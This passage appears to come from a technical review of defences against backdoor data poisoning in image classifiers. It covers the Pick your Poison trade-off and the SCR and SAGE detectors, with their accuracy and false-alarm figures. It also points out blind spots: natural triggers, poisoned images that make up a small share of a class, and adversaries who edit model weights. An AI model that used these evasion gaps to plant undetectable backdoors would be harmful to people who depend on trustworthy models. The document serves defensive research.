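An adversary can make a backdoor harder to remove by adding more poisoned examples, but this also makes it easier to detect. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, measured this trade-off by varying the number of poisoned images in six attacks on image classifiers. Defenders could detect the backdoor when there were too many poisoned images, and could remove it with little loss of accuracy when there were too few. Backdoors in larger models were easier to detect but harder to remove.

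Their repair method changes the model's internal representations as much as possible while preserving its accuracy on a small trusted set. The detector then compares the suspect model with the repaired copy and searches for a pattern that only the suspect model is unusually sensitive to. With trusted data equal to 1% of CIFAR-10 or 2.5% of ImageNet, the defences repaired every poisoned model, and accuracy fell by no more than 2%. Adversaries who could edit the model's weights avoided much of the trade-off.

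All six attacks altered the image, so the results don't show how the trade-off works for natural triggers. When the trigger is an ordinary photograph of a plane, there is no added pattern for a search to reconstruct. The repair could also harm honest groups without anyone noticing, because a random 1% of CIFAR-10 has only a 26% chance of including a green car, and a two-point loss of accuracy is more than 30 times the green cars' share of the data.

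### What the detectors of late 2026 were tested on

*SCR* is designed to account for honest variety before looking for poison. For each suspect image, it finds the mixture of clean reference images from the same class that best reproduces the image's internal representation, then subtracts that mixture. If many of the remainders in a class point in the same direction, and far more strongly than in other classes, SCR flags the images that lie furthest in that direction.

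With 30 reference images per class, SCR found more than 99.5% of poisoned images on average on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with average false alarm rates below 2%. It removed nothing from the unpoisoned versions of these datasets, although they also contain rare groups. The low false alarm rates depend on a step that compares classes. Without that step, they rose to between 47% and 63%.

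The main experiments didn't use a rare natural group as the trigger, and all three datasets have classes of equal size. The closest test was the BAAT attack, whose trigger is a meaningful attribute of the image instead of a fixed pattern. SCR detected every poisoned image in that test. But poisoned images made up roughly 9% or more of the attacked class in every test, while the 100 Southwest planes in the running example make up 2% of the images labelled "truck". The reference images may also miss small groups. A random sample of 30 CIFAR-10 cars has an 83% chance of including no green ones.

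SCR's false alarms are a small share of the whole dataset but may be a large share of the attacked class. In the BAAT test on CIFAR-10, the false alarm rate was 2.44%, or about 1,200 clean images. In the paper's illustrated example, only the attacked class passed the screening step. If that held in every run, all the false alarms fell on that class, and SCR deleted more than a quarter of its 4,500 clean images.

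The effect shows up after retraining. The table compares SCR with an ideal filter that deletes exactly the poisoned images.

| Dataset | Overall accuracy, SCR | Overall accuracy, ideal filter | Attacked class, SCR | Attacked class, ideal filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 94.9% | 93.0% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.8% | 74.6% | 86.3% | 89.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 63.1% | 63.0% | 85.8% | 88.2% |

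Overall accuracy hardly differs, but accuracy on the attacked class falls by two to four points. The paper doesn't report the loss for individual subpopulations, where it could be larger.

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) gives the defender a few examples that an expert has confirmed as poisoned and some confirmed as clean. SAGE compares every other training image with these examples and deletes it if a vote weighted by similarity classifies it as poisoned. On CIFAR-10, SAGE needed only two poisoned examples and two clean ones per class to find at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average in attacks that target a single test image. Between a third and a half of the deleted images were clean. SAGE was less effective against backdoors with added patterns, cutting their success rates from around 90% or more to between 13% and 46%.

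SAGE's tests included no rare natural triggers or imbalanced training data, while RPP's included unequal classes but only artificial triggers. One SAGE experiment is still relevant to imbalance. When Han and colleagues drew the verified clean examples at random instead of equally from each class, SAGE deleted between 1,500 and 2,200 clean images, up from about 200. Many of the deleted images were evidently of kinds that had no verified example.

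Two randomly chosen cars have about a 1% chance of including a green one, so a rare subpopulation would almost always be missing from such a small sample. The defender would also struggle to find poisoned examples. If 100 of 50,000 images were poisoned, an expert would have to inspect about 1,000 random images to find two. SAGE compares only what images look like, not how they are labelled, so if an expert confirmed that two photographs of Southwest planes were poisoned, it would probably delete the correctly labelled photographs of Southwest planes along with the poisoned ones.
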